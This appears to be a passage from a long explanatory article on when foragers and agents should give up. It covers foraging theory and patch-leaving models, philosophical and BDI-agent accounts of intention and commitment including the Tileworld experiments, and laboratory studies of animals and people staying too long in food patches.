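- In a wood where every tree holds exactly ten, the bird now expects nine more. It has learned nothing about the tree, so each find should shorten its stay.
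- In a wood where the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, it still expects ten more. The two effects cancel exactly, and a find shouldn't change its plans.
- In a wood where half the trees are bare and half hold twenty, it now expects nineteen more, so the find should lengthen its stay.

The woodpeckers' logs combine the opposite cases. The first seed proves that the log has food, which is a strong reason to stay. The bird then knows how many seeds the log held at the start, so each further seed it finds only reduces the number left.

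A period without food is also evidence about how rich a patch is. In the 2020 model by Kilpatrick and colleagues, the forager keeps a running score of how likely it is to be in a rich patch rather than a poor one. If a rich patch yields two items a minute and a poor one yields one, and feeding hardly depletes either, each find raises the score by log 2, or about 0.69, and each minute without food lowers it by 1. About 42 seconds without food cancels out one find. The forager leaves when the score falls below a threshold, so after a lucky start it will wait longer without food before leaving.

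Green's 1989 paper works out how much a forager can gain from using this kind of evidence when prey are clumped. The average patch in the example holds five prey, but about 30% hold none. Searching a whole patch takes one unit of time and travelling takes a tenth of a unit. A naive forager that searches every patch completely gets 5/1.1, or 4.545 prey per unit of time, whereas the best rule gets 8.074. After time t with x finds, the forager's expected rate of finding prey is

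(0.5 + x) / (0.1 + t)

After 0.05 units of time with no finds, the expected rate is 3.3. If the forager then makes a find, the expected rate jumps to 10, well above what the forager can average elsewhere.

The best cut-off for this expected rate changes during a visit. Olsson and Holmgren showed that, for clumped prey, the more prey an ideal forager has found, the higher the expected rate at which it leaves. As Green puts it, the longer a forager has been in a patch, the better its opinion of the patch must be for it to stay. Early in a visit, it should accept a poor rate because it still has a lot to learn about the patch.

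Stephens and Charnov objected in 1982 that Oaten's model assumes all patches look alike, when a real forager can often tell a large bush from a small one before searching it. Green tested how much this matters by adding smaller patches to the example above, half the size and with half as many prey on average. A forager that used the same leaving rule for both sizes lost only about 1% of its best rate, whereas one that ignored what it found while searching lost about 43%. Green cautions that one example can't settle the matter for other environments. The result would presumably differ if size were a better guide to the number of prey.

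### When the forager must also learn about its environment

Oaten's forager doesn't know what the next patch holds, but it knows how common rich patches are and how much food they hold. An animal new to an area knows neither of these, and *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) models a forager that has to learn both while it feeds. The paper is entirely theoretical and mostly covers environments with one or two types of patch.

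In their model, each item the forager eats reduces the rate at which it finds the next one by a fixed amount. If the rate drops sharply after a few items, the patch was small, and if it hardly drops, the patch was large. For all but the poorest patches, a forager can therefore learn the richness of a type of patch faster when food runs down than when it doesn't, up to nearly three times as fast in their example.

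Depletion doesn't help a forager learn what fraction of patches are rich, because each visit provides information about only one patch, however long the forager stays. Even if it identifies every patch correctly, the expected squared error of its estimate after n visits is about p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true fraction. If 40% of trees are rich, the estimate of a bird that has visited 24 of them will typically still be off by about ten percentage points.

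A forager that values information for its own sake should therefore stay longer or leave sooner depending on what it doesn't know. If all patches are alike but it is unsure how much they hold, it should stay longer than a forager that only wants food, because the end of a visit, when food comes slowly, is informative. If it knows what rich and poor patches yield but not how common they are, it should leave rich patches early to sample more patches. A bird new to a wood that leaves a rich tree early may be finding out how common such trees are. Kilpatrick and El Hady predict that its visits to rich trees will lengthen as it learns, which would distinguish it from a bird that cares less about food.

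They also compared the best fixed-number rule, under which a forager leaves after a set number of finds, with the best giving-up-time rule, under which it leaves when the gap since its last find grows too long. Half the patches were richer than average and half were poorer by the same proportion. They scored both rules against an ideal forager that knows each patch's type on arrival. Counting finds achieves 99.9% of the ideal rate when all patches are the same, but this falls to 27% as the patches become more different. Timing the gaps achieves about 89% throughout. The two rules do equally well when rich patches start out about 24% better than average and poor ones 24% worse.

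This gives a threshold for the effect Iwasa and colleagues described. A find should make an animal leave sooner if patches are nearly uniform, and stay longer if they vary by more than about 24%. An animal that switches from leaving sooner to staying longer may have noticed that patches have become more variable, with no change in how much it wants food. An experimenter could test this by changing how much patches vary while keeping their average richness the same. The 24% threshold depends on the values used for travel time, depletion and average richness, so the direction of the switch is a safer prediction than the exact point where it happens.

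Their results also show that many rules do nearly as well as the best one, as in the woodpecker table, only if the forager already has a good rule. In their simulations, a forager that had to discover a giving-up time by trial and error reached only 74% to 80% of the ideal rate, while one that inferred what kind of patch it was in reached 95% to 96%.

Inference has an advantage only when the forager's beliefs are roughly correct. A forager that overestimated how fast patches ran down by up to about 50% left too early and lost a little food, but it still did better than the best rule based on gaps. A forager that underestimated the rate by more than about 25% would score highest on a measure of persistence, but its intake collapsed because it was waiting to collect more items than the patch had ever held.

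### Patch leaving as an optimal stopping problem

Optimal stopping is the problem of choosing when to end a process to maximize the expected payoff. Once C is known, leaving a patch becomes an optimal stopping problem. Each visit is a gamble that the forager can end at any time, where each find adds to the payoff and each minute subtracts C. Green's backward calculation is a standard way to solve such problems when they have a last step.

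The economist Martin Weitzman solved a related problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains a prize of unknown size, and the searcher can keep only one prize. Weitzman showed that each box has a reservation value, which depends only on that box. Leaving aside any delay in opening it, this is the number z for which

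cost of opening = E[max(prize − z, 0)]

A box's reservation value is the prize a searcher would already need to have in hand to be indifferent between opening it and stopping. The best policy is to open boxes from the highest reservation value to the lowest, and to stop once the best prize so far is larger than the reservation value of every box still closed.

Suppose there are two boxes, each costing 1 to open. The safe box is certain to contain a prize of 5, so its reservation value is 4. The risky box has a one in four chance of containing 10 and is otherwise empty. Its reservation value is 6, because 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 1. The searcher should open the risky box first, even though on its own it would bring an average profit of only 1.5, compared with 4 for the safe one. If it is empty, the searcher can still open the safe box. This plan brings an average profit of 4.5, compared with 4.25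 for opening the safe box first and then trying the risky one. As with the woodpecker's third hole, the value of looking comes from what the searcher can do after seeing the result. If the risky box contains the 10, the searcher should stop and leave the safe box unopened, even though it holds a prize of 5 and costs only 1 to open.

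## Theory: when an agent should drop an intention or a goal

A woodpecker that leaves a log can go to another, and it knows roughly what the average log is worth. A student three years into a doctorate has no such average because she will probably only do one, and alternatives such as law school are too different to compare as easily as food per minute. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore asked what should make an agent give up an aim it has adopted.

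### Why it can be rational to resist reconsidering

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential answer in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) reports that Bratman treats an intention as a partial plan the agent has committed to carrying out, not only a combination of desires and beliefs. Someone can want to go to two parties on the same evening, but once she intends to go to one, she stops comparing them and arranges a lift. *Grit* (Morton and Paul, 2019) reports that, on Bratman's view, part of an intention's role is to resist reconsideration. People generally achieve more if they have an unreflective habit of leaving a plan alone until they meet a significant problem with it.

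Agents should avoid constantly reconsidering their intentions, mainly because thinking takes time. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, gives the example of someone committed to being at the airport at six. If no taxi comes, she walks to a better spot, rents a car or asks a friend for a lift. She doesn't spend the day working out whether to be in a café at six instead. Singh accepts that she will miss some opportunities this way, and he also warns against over-committing, for example by hijacking a bus to get to the airport.

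A rough calculation shows how often an agent should reconsider. Suppose a worker stops after every n minutes of work to reconsider her plan, which takes her r minutes. In any minute there is also a small chance, λ, that something happens to make the plan pointless, and on average she then works for another n/2 minutes before she finds out. For each minute of work, she loses about

r/n + λn/2

minutes. The loss is smallest when n = √(2r/λ). If reconsidering takes one minute and plans become pointless about once in 200 minutes, she should reconsider every 20 minutes. If the world changes four times as fast, she should do it every 10 minutes. If it changes at the original speed but reconsidering takes four minutes, she should do it every 40.

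Morton and Paul report that Bratman thinks an agent should reconsider a plan when the world differs in some relevant way from what the agent expected when making it. He also favours occasional reconsideration without such a surprise when the stakes are high and the agent can think calmly and with little effort.

### Testing commitment in a simulated world

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, the computer scientists Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a simulated world in which they could measure whether commitment helps an agent. A robot moves tiles around a grid to fill holes and scores points for each hole it fills. Objects appear and disappear unpredictably, at rates the experimenter chooses, so a hole may vanish while the robot is on its way there.

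In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which stick to their plans, with cautious ones, which keep reconsidering. Pollack reports in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that their simulations showed that commitment is a workable strategy. She then repeated the test in a more complex version of Tileworld, where the robot also had to manage its fuel and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of a hole.

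Pollack's agents filtered out options that conflicted with their current plan, unless an option looked important enough to trigger an override. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to consider every change it noticed. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination and 80,000 time steps in each trial.

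More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent beat the least committed one by a statistically significant margin at every speed except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied too much for a difference to show, because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly every task.

The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, peaked and then shrank, though it never became a disadvantage at the speeds Pollack tested. She explains that faster change makes both deliberation and missed opportunities more harmful. In a slow world, the agent has little to reconsider and plenty of time to do it. As the pace increases, it has more options to think about and less time to act on them, so ignoring most of them helps more. At still higher speeds, it can complete only a small share of its tasks, and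 it loses more by ignoring a good opportunity.

All these robots worked for the same rewards, so a robot that kept changing its plans differed in its policy about when to deliberate, not in how much it valued filling holes. Each robot faced a long series of tasks and ended with a total score, so the experimenters could tell which policy was better. The doctoral student has no comparable series of tasks or total score. Pollack also describes the Tileworld as intentionally artificial.

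### Goals that end only in success or impossibility

An agent that rarely reconsiders still needs some condition under which it will stop. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried in 1990 to state such conditions in formal logic. In their theory, an agent has a persistent goal to bring something about if three things are true:

- It has chosen that the outcome should come about later.
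- It believes that the outcome has not come about yet.
- It will not abandon that choice until it believes either that the outcome has come about or that it never will.

Cohen and Levesque define an intention as a special kind of persistent goal. An agent with a persistent goal, like McDougall's guinea-pig, never drops the goal for being too much trouble.

Singh objects with the case of Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Joe has not reached Mars and doesn't think it impossible. An agent with a persistent goal would have carried on, so the definition implies that Joe never had one. An observer who sees a bird leave food behind and concludes that it wasn't hungry makes the same mistake, but here the mistake is built into the meaning of the word "goal".

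Cohen and Levesque also describe a weaker, relativized commitment, which an agent can drop when its reason for the goal lapses. For example, a researcher flying to a conference to give a talk can cancel the flight if the organisers cancel the talk. Singh replies that this doesn't help Joe, whose reason is that he wants the history books to remember him as a pioneer of interplanetary travel. Learning about the training doesn't weaken that reason.

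Joe could have made his intention depend on a different condition, such as the training being bearable, but that would cover only the drawbacks he thought of in advance. A condition such as "as long as it is worth it" would cover every drawback. Singh argues that this makes the intention redundant, because a rational agent would do what is worthwhile at each moment anyway. Joe would also have to keep checking whether the trip was still worth it, losing the time that a settled intention was supposed to save.

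### Three strengths of commitment

Rao and Georgeff treat commitment as a policy for keeping or revising intentions. They define three such policies and allow different agents to have different ones.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | What Joe does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | Carries on |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | Carries on |
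| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Can stop, if he gives up the goal |

Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent holds an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. The belief may be false, unless the agent's beliefs are always true.

Joe can quit over the cost only under open-minded commitment. Rao and Georgeff distinguish goals from desires. An agent's desires can conflict, but its goals are desires it has chosen to pursue, and they must be consistent with each other and believed by the agent to be achievable. Joe can therefore drop Mars as a goal and still wish he could go there. Someone who sees him leave the training programme can tell that he has stopped pursuing Mars, but not whether he still wishes to go. The theory allows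 Joe to stop but doesn't specify when he should, because Rao and Georgeff leave the reconsideration of intentions to other work.

They also mention a mixed policy that they find particularly interesting, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. The agent can change its goal, but it won't reconsider a method once it has committed to one. Under this policy, Joe could leave the Mars programme if he stopped wanting fame. If he still wanted it, he would have to endure the training for as long as Mars remained possible, even if he could become famous more easily another way. James's frog under the upturned jar does the reverse, keeping its end and changing its means.

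### Commitment as a budget

Singh proposes that an agent should be no more committed to a means than to the end it serves, since there is usually more than one way to reach an end. He treats commitment as the amount of effort the agent is prepared to make. When the agent adopts an intention, it sets this amount equal to the benefit it expects from success. Each action uses up some of the effort, and the agent must eventually deliberate again, once every available action would take more than remains. It can then drop the intention or renew it with a new allotment of effort.

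Suppose Joe thinks the trip is worth 100 units of effort, and each month of training takes 30. After three months he has 10 units left, which isn't enough for another month, so he has to reconsider. He can now quit because the goal takes too much effort, even though it is still possible, and he hasn't had to reconsider it every day.

However, the budget tracks what Joe has spent, and his decision should depend on the remaining cost and benefit. If he learns in the first week that the training lasts a year, it will cost 360 units for a benefit of 100. Singh's rules allow him to reconsider at once but don't require it until the budget runs low. The opposite problem arises if the training lasts four months. After three months, Joe needs only 30 more units for a benefit of 100, so he should renew his commitment even though the total cost will be 120.

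### When the agent begins to doubt that it will succeed

Joe gave up because of what he learned about the cost, whereas a doctoral student whose papers keep getting rejected is learning about her chances of success. The philosophers Morton and Paul argue that people often abandon long-term goals because they lose confidence, and that weakness of will is a poor explanation for many of these cases. A student who skips a day's writing out of temptation can start again the next day, but one who no longer believes that her efforts will pay off may leave for good, even if she values the career as much as ever.

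Morton and Paul cite an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker on a kind of spatial reasoning test on which men usually outscore women. The difference effectively disappeared when the experimenters required everyone to answer every question. Morton and Paul take this as evidence that confidence can affect performance by changing how easily people give up.

Losing confidence can make quitting look like the only rational choice. Suppose a student values an academic career at 100 and a legal one at 60, and puts her chances of success at 60% in academia and 90% in law. Academia then has an expected value of 60 and law 54, so she stays in academia. Suppose too that journals reject 80% of the early papers of students who will eventually succeed in academia, and all the early papers of those who won't. After two rejections, her chance of an academic career falls to 49%, and law has the higher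 expected value. Yet 64% of the students who would have succeeded also start with two rejections. Morton and Paul argue that people who quit as soon as another option looks better will be unable to finish most difficult projects, unless they are lucky and meet few setbacks.

The student can solve part of this problem by treating her decision as an optimal stopping problem. If law school will still take her later, she can submit one more paper before she decides. The paper has about a 10% chance of acceptance, and on these assumptions acceptance would prove that she will make it. Waiting is therefore worth about 58.5, minus whatever she loses by writing the paper, compared with 54 for leaving now. Like a woodpecker trying a third hole after two empty ones, she can persist while being realistic about her chances. This reasoning no longer supports staying if she would lose more than about 4.5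 by writing the paper, or if the offer from law school is about to expire.

Morton and Paul want to explain how persistence can be rational even when an agent has other good options. They reject a policy of refusing to reconsider, because quitting is often right and an agent needs to notice when it is. Lara Buchak's account of faith allows a person who is confident enough at the start to commit to a hypothesis without looking for counterevidence, if the commitment has the best expected value after allowing for risk. Morton and Paul reply that people often can't foresee the costs, and that a writer who never asks for feedback won't learn what to improve. Berislav Marušić argues that someone who sincerely resolves to do something that is up to her should believe she will do it, and should use evidence of difficulty to plan rather than to predict. Morton and Paul answer that in most cases that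 call for grit, a person can't know whether continued effort will be enough.

Their own view is that commitment can properly change how much evidence a person needs before she concludes that she will fail. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) describes this as a disposition to require especially strong evidence before revising an initially positive view of one's chances. The student might, for example, keep her original estimate until the odds against her reach ten to one. That would take 13 rejections in a row, and fewer than 6% of the students who would have succeeded start that badly. The drawback is that a student who was never going to succeed writes 13 papers instead of two.

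Morton and Paul deny that this licenses wishful thinking, although the student's hopes help to determine what she believes. They argue that she doesn't treat the usefulness of a belief as a reason to hold it. Practical considerations affect the standard she applies, and the evidence determines whether her situation meets it. On their view, a wishful thinker is someone whom no number of rejections would convince. They accept that some people persist out of delusional optimism and ought to quit given their evidence.

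This reply shows that the student's optimism has a limit, but she may not need it at all. A juror who demands proof beyond reasonable doubt can think a defendant is probably guilty and still vote to acquit. The student could likewise demand strong evidence before quitting while admitting that she will probably fail. Morton and Paul disagree, because they think a rational agent would see it as unreasonably obstinate to persist while believing that other good options are significantly more likely to pay off. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the further problem of reconciling a person's reasoning before she commits to a goal with her reasoning afterwards. A student with 12 rejections might rightly carry on with her doctorate, even though she would advise a friend with the same record not to start one.

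How high the standard should be also depends on a person's circumstances. Morton and Paul suggest that someone living in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better by being more responsive to bad news. Eleven extra papers may be an acceptable risk for a student with savings but ruinous for one without. The two students may want the career equally even if the poorer one leaves after three rejections and the richer one after 13.

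Morton and Paul set aside people who quit because they have permanently changed their minds about a goal's worth. Such people haven't shown a lack of grit, and Joe seems to be one of them if he decides that Mars isn't worth the training. But Morton and Paul warn that losing confidence can distort a person's values, as when a student decides after bad feedback that scholarship was never worthwhile. She and Joe might both say that the goal wasn't worth the trouble, but an easier training programme should bring Joe back, whereas a lighter workload would do little for a student who no longer believes that any journal will accept her work.

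## Laboratory experiments on patch leaving in animals and people

To test whether a forager leaves a patch when the marginal value theorem predicts it should, a researcher needs to know the gain function and the travel time between patches. Both are hard to measure in the wild, but an experimenter can set them in a laboratory.

In 1977 the biologist R. J. Cowie tested the theorem with captive great tits, small European woodland birds. The patches were pots of sawdust with pieces of mealworm hidden inside, all equally good at the start. Cowie changed the unrewarded time between patches by fitting the pots with lids, which were easy to remove in one environment and hard in the other. The birds stayed longer in a patch when the next one took longer to reach, as the theorem predicts.

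The length of their stays matched the prediction less well. Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, report that the average stay was close to the prediction in five of Cowie's experiments and 20% to 50% longer than predicted in the other seven. Errors of that size can have little effect on the average rate. The bird in the earlier worked example, which should stay 8.6 minutes on each tree, loses about 1% of its average rate by staying 20% too long and about 4.5% by staying 50% too long.

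Cassini, Kacelnik and Segura found the same pattern in 1990 with guinea pigs and screaming hairy armadillos. Each animal moved between two patches, one better than the other, over many trials. Both species changed their behaviour in the predicted direction, but wherever the length of stay differed significantly from the prediction, it was longer. In 1993, Cassini and other colleagues found that guinea pigs again stayed too long.

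Garcia, Gupta and Wikenheiser (2023), in *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats*, let ten rats run between two square arenas joined by a corridor. Dispensers above each arena dropped sugar pellets at increasing intervals, starting at about 15 seconds on the standard schedule. When a rat entered the corridor and approached the far door, the door behind it closed. The far door then opened either immediately or after 60 seconds. To find the best policy, the researchers simulated every pair of stays from 0 to 600 seconds, 500 times for each kind of session. When the far door opened immediately, they counted the journey as five seconds, because a rat takes about that long to run down the corridor.

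Travel time affected how long the rats stayed in a patch more than anything else the experimenters varied. Rats also left a patch sooner when the other patch started out richer, even though their current patch was no different. A forager that responds to opportunity cost should do this. But the rats stayed longer than the best simulated policy would have, and males overstayed more than females.

### How often foragers stay too long

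Nonacs looked for a pattern in such errors across 26 studies and found that foragers fairly consistently stayed too long. Carmel and Ben-Haim then surveyed 26 studies and found that animals stayed longer than the theorem predicts in 19, behaved as it predicts in four, and made some other error in three. The two surveys share 24 studies, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

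The size of the error varied widely among the 19 studies. Bluegill sunfish stayed between 4% and 157% too long, and some fruit flies in a large cage stayed up to 25 times longer than predicted. Lima's woodpeckers are also among the 19 because they searched too many holes in empty logs, but by Green's calculation they still achieved about 94% of the best possible rate. In the worked example, staying 157% too long would reduce the bird's average rate by about 23%. The count therefore shows that foragers usually stay too long, but not that they usually lose much by it.

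In one experiment with starlings, 11 of 12 birds stayed as long as predicted, but male dung flies ended copulation about 14% too early. Great tits in one study and rats in another stayed too long in poor patches and left rich ones too soon, an error also found in people.

### Settling for enough food

Carmel and Ben-Haim think foragers stay too long because they aren't trying to maximize their intake. On this account, a forager needs a certain amount of food to survive, and it chooses the option that would still provide that amount if the forager's estimates were badly wrong. Carmel and Ben-Haim call this robust satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for settling for what is good enough.

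Suppose a bird has an hour left to feed. It estimates that its present tree will yield 4 units of energy a minute and the next tree 5, and that flying there will use 30 units. Staying should bring in 240 units and moving 270, so a bird that maximizes its expected energy will move. But if the bird needs only 100 units to survive, it can stay and still get enough even if the tree yields about 58% less than expected. If it moves, it must also replace the energy used in flight, so it can tolerate a shortfall of only about 57%. A bird that wants the safest way to get 100 units should therefore stay.

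In general, let g₀ be the estimated rate in the present patch, g₁ the rate elsewhere, t the time left, c the cost of moving and G the amount the forager needs. The largest shortfalls it can tolerate are

staying: 1 − G/(g₀t)

moving: 1 − (G + c)/(g₁t)

These are equal when g₀ = g₁G/(G + c). As the tree runs down, a bird that needs 100 units should leave when its rate falls to about 3.85 units a minute, and one that needs 200 at about 4.35. A bird that maximizes would leave at 4.5. The needier bird leaves sooner, so on this account a long stay is a sign of comfort rather than hunger.

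The 19 studies of over-staying fit this account, but they also fit any other that predicts foragers stay too long. This account's distinctive prediction is that animals leave sooner when they need more, but Carmel and Ben-Haim say they couldn't quantify need. They argue that the animals' needs were low because some had unlimited food and none died. In other experiments, though, the animals' diet held them at 80% to 90% of their original weight, which suggests their needs weren't low. An experiment would provide stronger evidence if it raised the amount that animals needed each day and found that they left patches sooner.

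### Experiments with people

In 2015 Sara Constantino and Nathaniel Daw used a virtual patch-foraging task to study how the richness of an environment affects people's decisions to leave a patch. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, report that the participants broadly followed the optimal policy but tended to stay too long.

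In Simonelli's own experiment, 34 people played a video game in which they steered an astronaut through four areas, each with five treasure boxes. In a rich area the first box held 8 coins, the second 7, and so on down to 4. In a poor area the boxes held from 5 coins down to 1. In some games all four areas were rich, and in others only two were. Players knew which kind of game they were in, but they had to open a box to find out whether an area was rich. They had 25 or 50 seconds of searching time. On average, they took 3.4 seconds to reach another box in the same area and 6.1 seconds to reach one in a new area.

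With unlimited time and unlimited rich areas, a player would do best to open three boxes in each, which brings in 21 coins every 12.9 seconds, or 1.63 a second. Opening two would bring in 1.58 a second, and opening four would bring in 1.59. But the real game soon ended, so the marginal value theorem didn't apply. Simonelli and colleagues calculated the best policy by working through every possible sequence of moves, using each player's own average speeds.

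In games with both rich and poor areas, players opened too few boxes when the first area was rich and too many when it was poor. Occasional random choices could explain both errors, because the best number of boxes was often the most or the fewest a player could open. In a long game, for example, it was often best to open all five boxes in a rich area, and in a short game to open only one in a poor area. A player choosing at random could then err only by leaving too early in the first case and staying too long in the second.

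Over 40 trials, the players earned more coins, moved faster and opened fewer boxes in the first area. Simonelli and colleagues interpret the drop in boxes opened as a decline in over-staying. However, this trend combines rich and poor areas. Opening fewer boxes would have improved play in poor areas but worsened it in rich ones, which players left too early on average.

*Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people with 18 gerbils on tasks with the same pattern of rewards. The people earned money for each target they found on computer displays, and the gerbils poked their noses into two food spouts. Patches came in three qualities, with no signal to tell them apart, and the chance of another reward fell exponentially during a visit.

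Giving-up times varied far more among the people, with a range of 14.4 seconds, than among the gerbils, with a range of 3.6 seconds. Güldener and colleagues divided 42 of the people into two equal groups. The patient group waited 10.4 seconds on average after the last find, and the impatient group 4.1 seconds. People who stayed longer in each patch earned less over the whole session, with a correlation of −0.72 among those tested in an ordinary laboratory and −0.65 among those in a brain scanner.

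The patient people also left when their estimated rate of finding targets was well below their average of 0.165 a second. But the researchers estimated this final rate as one divided by the giving-up time, so a group chosen for its long giving-up times was bound to have lower final rates than the other group. The patient people's lost earnings are better evidence that they stayed too long.

The impatient people left medium and poor patches at about the right time and the best ones slightly early. Güldener and colleagues conclude that the gerbils also followed the theorem, but their detailed results show that the gerbils left poor patches too early and that the quicker half also left the best patches too early.

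### Four explanations of over-staying

Researchers have proposed several reasons why foragers stay too long. Four of them predict different things about what should shorten the stay.

| Explanation | Why the forager stays too long | What should shorten its stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in the choice | It can't time its departure precisely, and leaving early is the more expensive mistake | Steadier timing |
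| Learning the structure | It doesn't yet know what kinds of patch exist | Experience of the environment |
| A wrong average | It thinks it would do worse elsewhere than it really would | Accurate information about the average rate |
| Costs left out | Leaving costs it something that the model ignores | A more valuable reward or an easier departure |

Noise can make over-staying sensible because leaving too early can lower a forager's average rate more than leaving too late. In the worked example, leaving five minutes too early lowers the bird's average rate by about 17%, compared with about 6% for leaving five minutes too late. If the bird always left five minutes before or after the moment it aimed for, with equal probability, it should aim for about 10.6 minutes instead of 8.6. Adler (1999) likewise found that a "blundering" forager stays longer on average than an ideal one when the environment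 is good enough.

Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed data from two computer games, with 39 and 29 players, and an experiment in which eight rats pressed levers for sugar water. All three groups stayed in patches too long on average. How long the same individual stayed in the same kind of patch also varied, typically by 20% to 50% of the average stay.

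In their model, the forager makes a weighted random choice at each step. If r is the current reward, the chance of leaving is

1 / (1 + e^(c + Br))

B is the weight the forager gives to reward, and c is a constant bias towards staying or leaving. With c = −4 and B = 0.2, for example, the chance of leaving is about 2% when the patch yields 40 units, 12% at 30 and 50% at 20.

In one game with exponentially declining patches, the richest began at 57.5 units and the poorest at 32.5. After about 7.6 seconds, a rich patch had declined to the state of a fresh poor one, and from then on the two were the same. The model therefore predicts that a player who seldom leaves in those first few seconds will leave rich patches about 7.6 seconds later on average than poor ones, with leaving times that vary no more. As predicted, both groups of players stayed longer in better patches, and the spread of their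 leaving times hardly changed.

The prediction differs for the rats because their rewards fell in equal steps. Scholey and colleagues found that foragers give each unit of reward less weight in a rich environment. With equal steps, this lower weight makes the chance of leaving rise more gradually, so departure times should vary more. The rats' departure times did vary more in the rich environment, although their average stay there was shorter.

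The variation did not noticeably shrink between the first and second halves of people's and rats' time in each environment. If it had come mainly from ignorance of the task, practice should have reduced it. This evidence is weaker for the rats because there were only eight.

These results are good evidence that the choice to leave is noisy, but they don't establish that noise causes over-staying. Scholey and colleagues suggest another cause, which they did not test directly: foragers base the weight they give to reward on the average reward rate of their environment, and set it too high. In the example above, raising this weight, B, from 0.2 to 0.25 cuts the chance of leaving at 20 units from 50% to 27%. A forager could make this mistake even if it knew everything about the rewards on offer.

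Nora Harhen and Aaron Bornstein proposed that over-staying can result from sensible learning about how an environment is structured. In the earlier example of a wood where half the trees hold twice as much food as the rest, a newcomer that has met only ordinary trees would stay 8.6 minutes on each one, when 4.1 would be best. Its choice is reasonable given what it has seen, and its stays should shorten as it finds more rich trees.

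Some animals do improve in this way. Carmel and Ben-Haim list an experiment in which parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects, stayed too long on poor patches but improved with experience. Simonelli's players also learned within a single game. Once they had visited two rich areas or two poor ones, they could work out what the other two were like, and they then left poor areas sooner and stayed longer in rich ones. This shows that people use knowledge of how the areas are structured when they decide to leave. Having to learn which areas were rich can't fully explain their errors, because the best policy in that game also started without knowing this.

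A forager may also know what kinds of patch exist but underestimate how well it could do overall. If the bird in the worked example puts its average rate 20% too low, it will stay 10.8 minutes instead of 8.6. It will stay too long in every patch, leaving each one when the rate there has fallen to the same low level. Güldener's patient participants fit this description fairly well. They waited about 11 seconds after their last find in poor patches, 10 in medium ones and 9.7 in good ones, and these differences were not statistically reliable.

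Those people may equally have known the average but disliked switching. If travel has a cost that the experimenter left out, the forager will also stay until its rate of reward is unusually low. In 2013, Andrew Wikenheiser and colleagues attributed overly patient foraging in rats to such subjective costs. These costs are hard to identify. In the 2023 rat experiment, for example, males and females moved around the arenas differently, but Garcia and colleagues found that this explained only part of the difference in how long they stayed.

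Changing the value of the reward could show whether people stay too long because they dislike switching patches or because they underestimate their average rate. In the earlier calculation, a bird that found travelling more taxing than feeding should cut its stay from 10.4 minutes to 8.8 if food became ten times as valuable. A bird that underestimates its average rate by 20% should stay 10.8 minutes however valuable the food is. So people paid ten times as much for each find should leave sooner if they dislike switching, but not if they underestimate their average rate.

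One of the games that Scholey and colleagues reanalysed came close to this test. Players collected berries for themselves in some blocks and for another person in others. If the cause is a dislike of switching, someone who cares less about the other person's berries should stay longer in each patch when collecting for that person. Scholey and colleagues used only the blocks in which players collected for themselves, because they were studying a different question.

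The four explanations can all be true at once, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others. For example, a newcomer that doesn't know about rich trees will misjudge the average because of it, and an animal with unsteady timing may also find travel tiring.

### How a zebrafish gives up

Experiments on patch leaving infer the cause of a departure from its timing, but in larval zebrafish, researchers have traced more of the process inside the brain. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu and colleagues (2019) put the fish in a virtual reality where the scene normally moved when the fish tried to swim. They then stopped the scene from responding, so that swimming no longer seemed to move the fish. The fish kept trying for tens of seconds, then became passive for about as long.

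Whole-brain recordings showed that certain neurons that release noradrenaline responded to failed attempts to swim. As the failures added up, calcium levels rose in radial astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells. By destroying some cells and activating others, Mu and colleagues showed that the neurons gradually activated the astrocytes, which then suppressed swimming.

A fish in this state looks the same as one with no inclination to swim, but it has tried repeatedly and its brain has registered the failures. The experiment doesn't test the marginal value theorem, because the fish had no second patch to go to. It does show that an animal's brain can actively make it give up in response to failure, so an observer should not mistake giving up for a lack of drive.

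### What a laboratory can and cannot fix

An experimenter can decide how quickly a patch runs down, how long travel takes and what the alternatives are. Garcia's rats received pellets on a timetable, so searching harder didn't bring them more food. In most foraging, though, the animal's behaviour helps determine what it gains. In *Gain curves in depletable food patches*, Olsson, Brown and Smith describe five search strategies that produce five different gain curves from the same patch. A researcher who assumes the wrong strategy will calculate the wrong departure time, and may wrongly conclude that the animal stayed too long.

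People also bring their own habits and preferences to an experiment. Simonelli's players moved between boxes faster when they had less time, so the experimenters could fix the game's layout but not the travel time. Every player received the same €10 gift card, so the coins were worth only as much as the player cared about collecting them. Güldener and colleagues paid for each find, which gives people a clearer reason to keep looking but doesn't control how bored they get or how much they dislike starting a new display.

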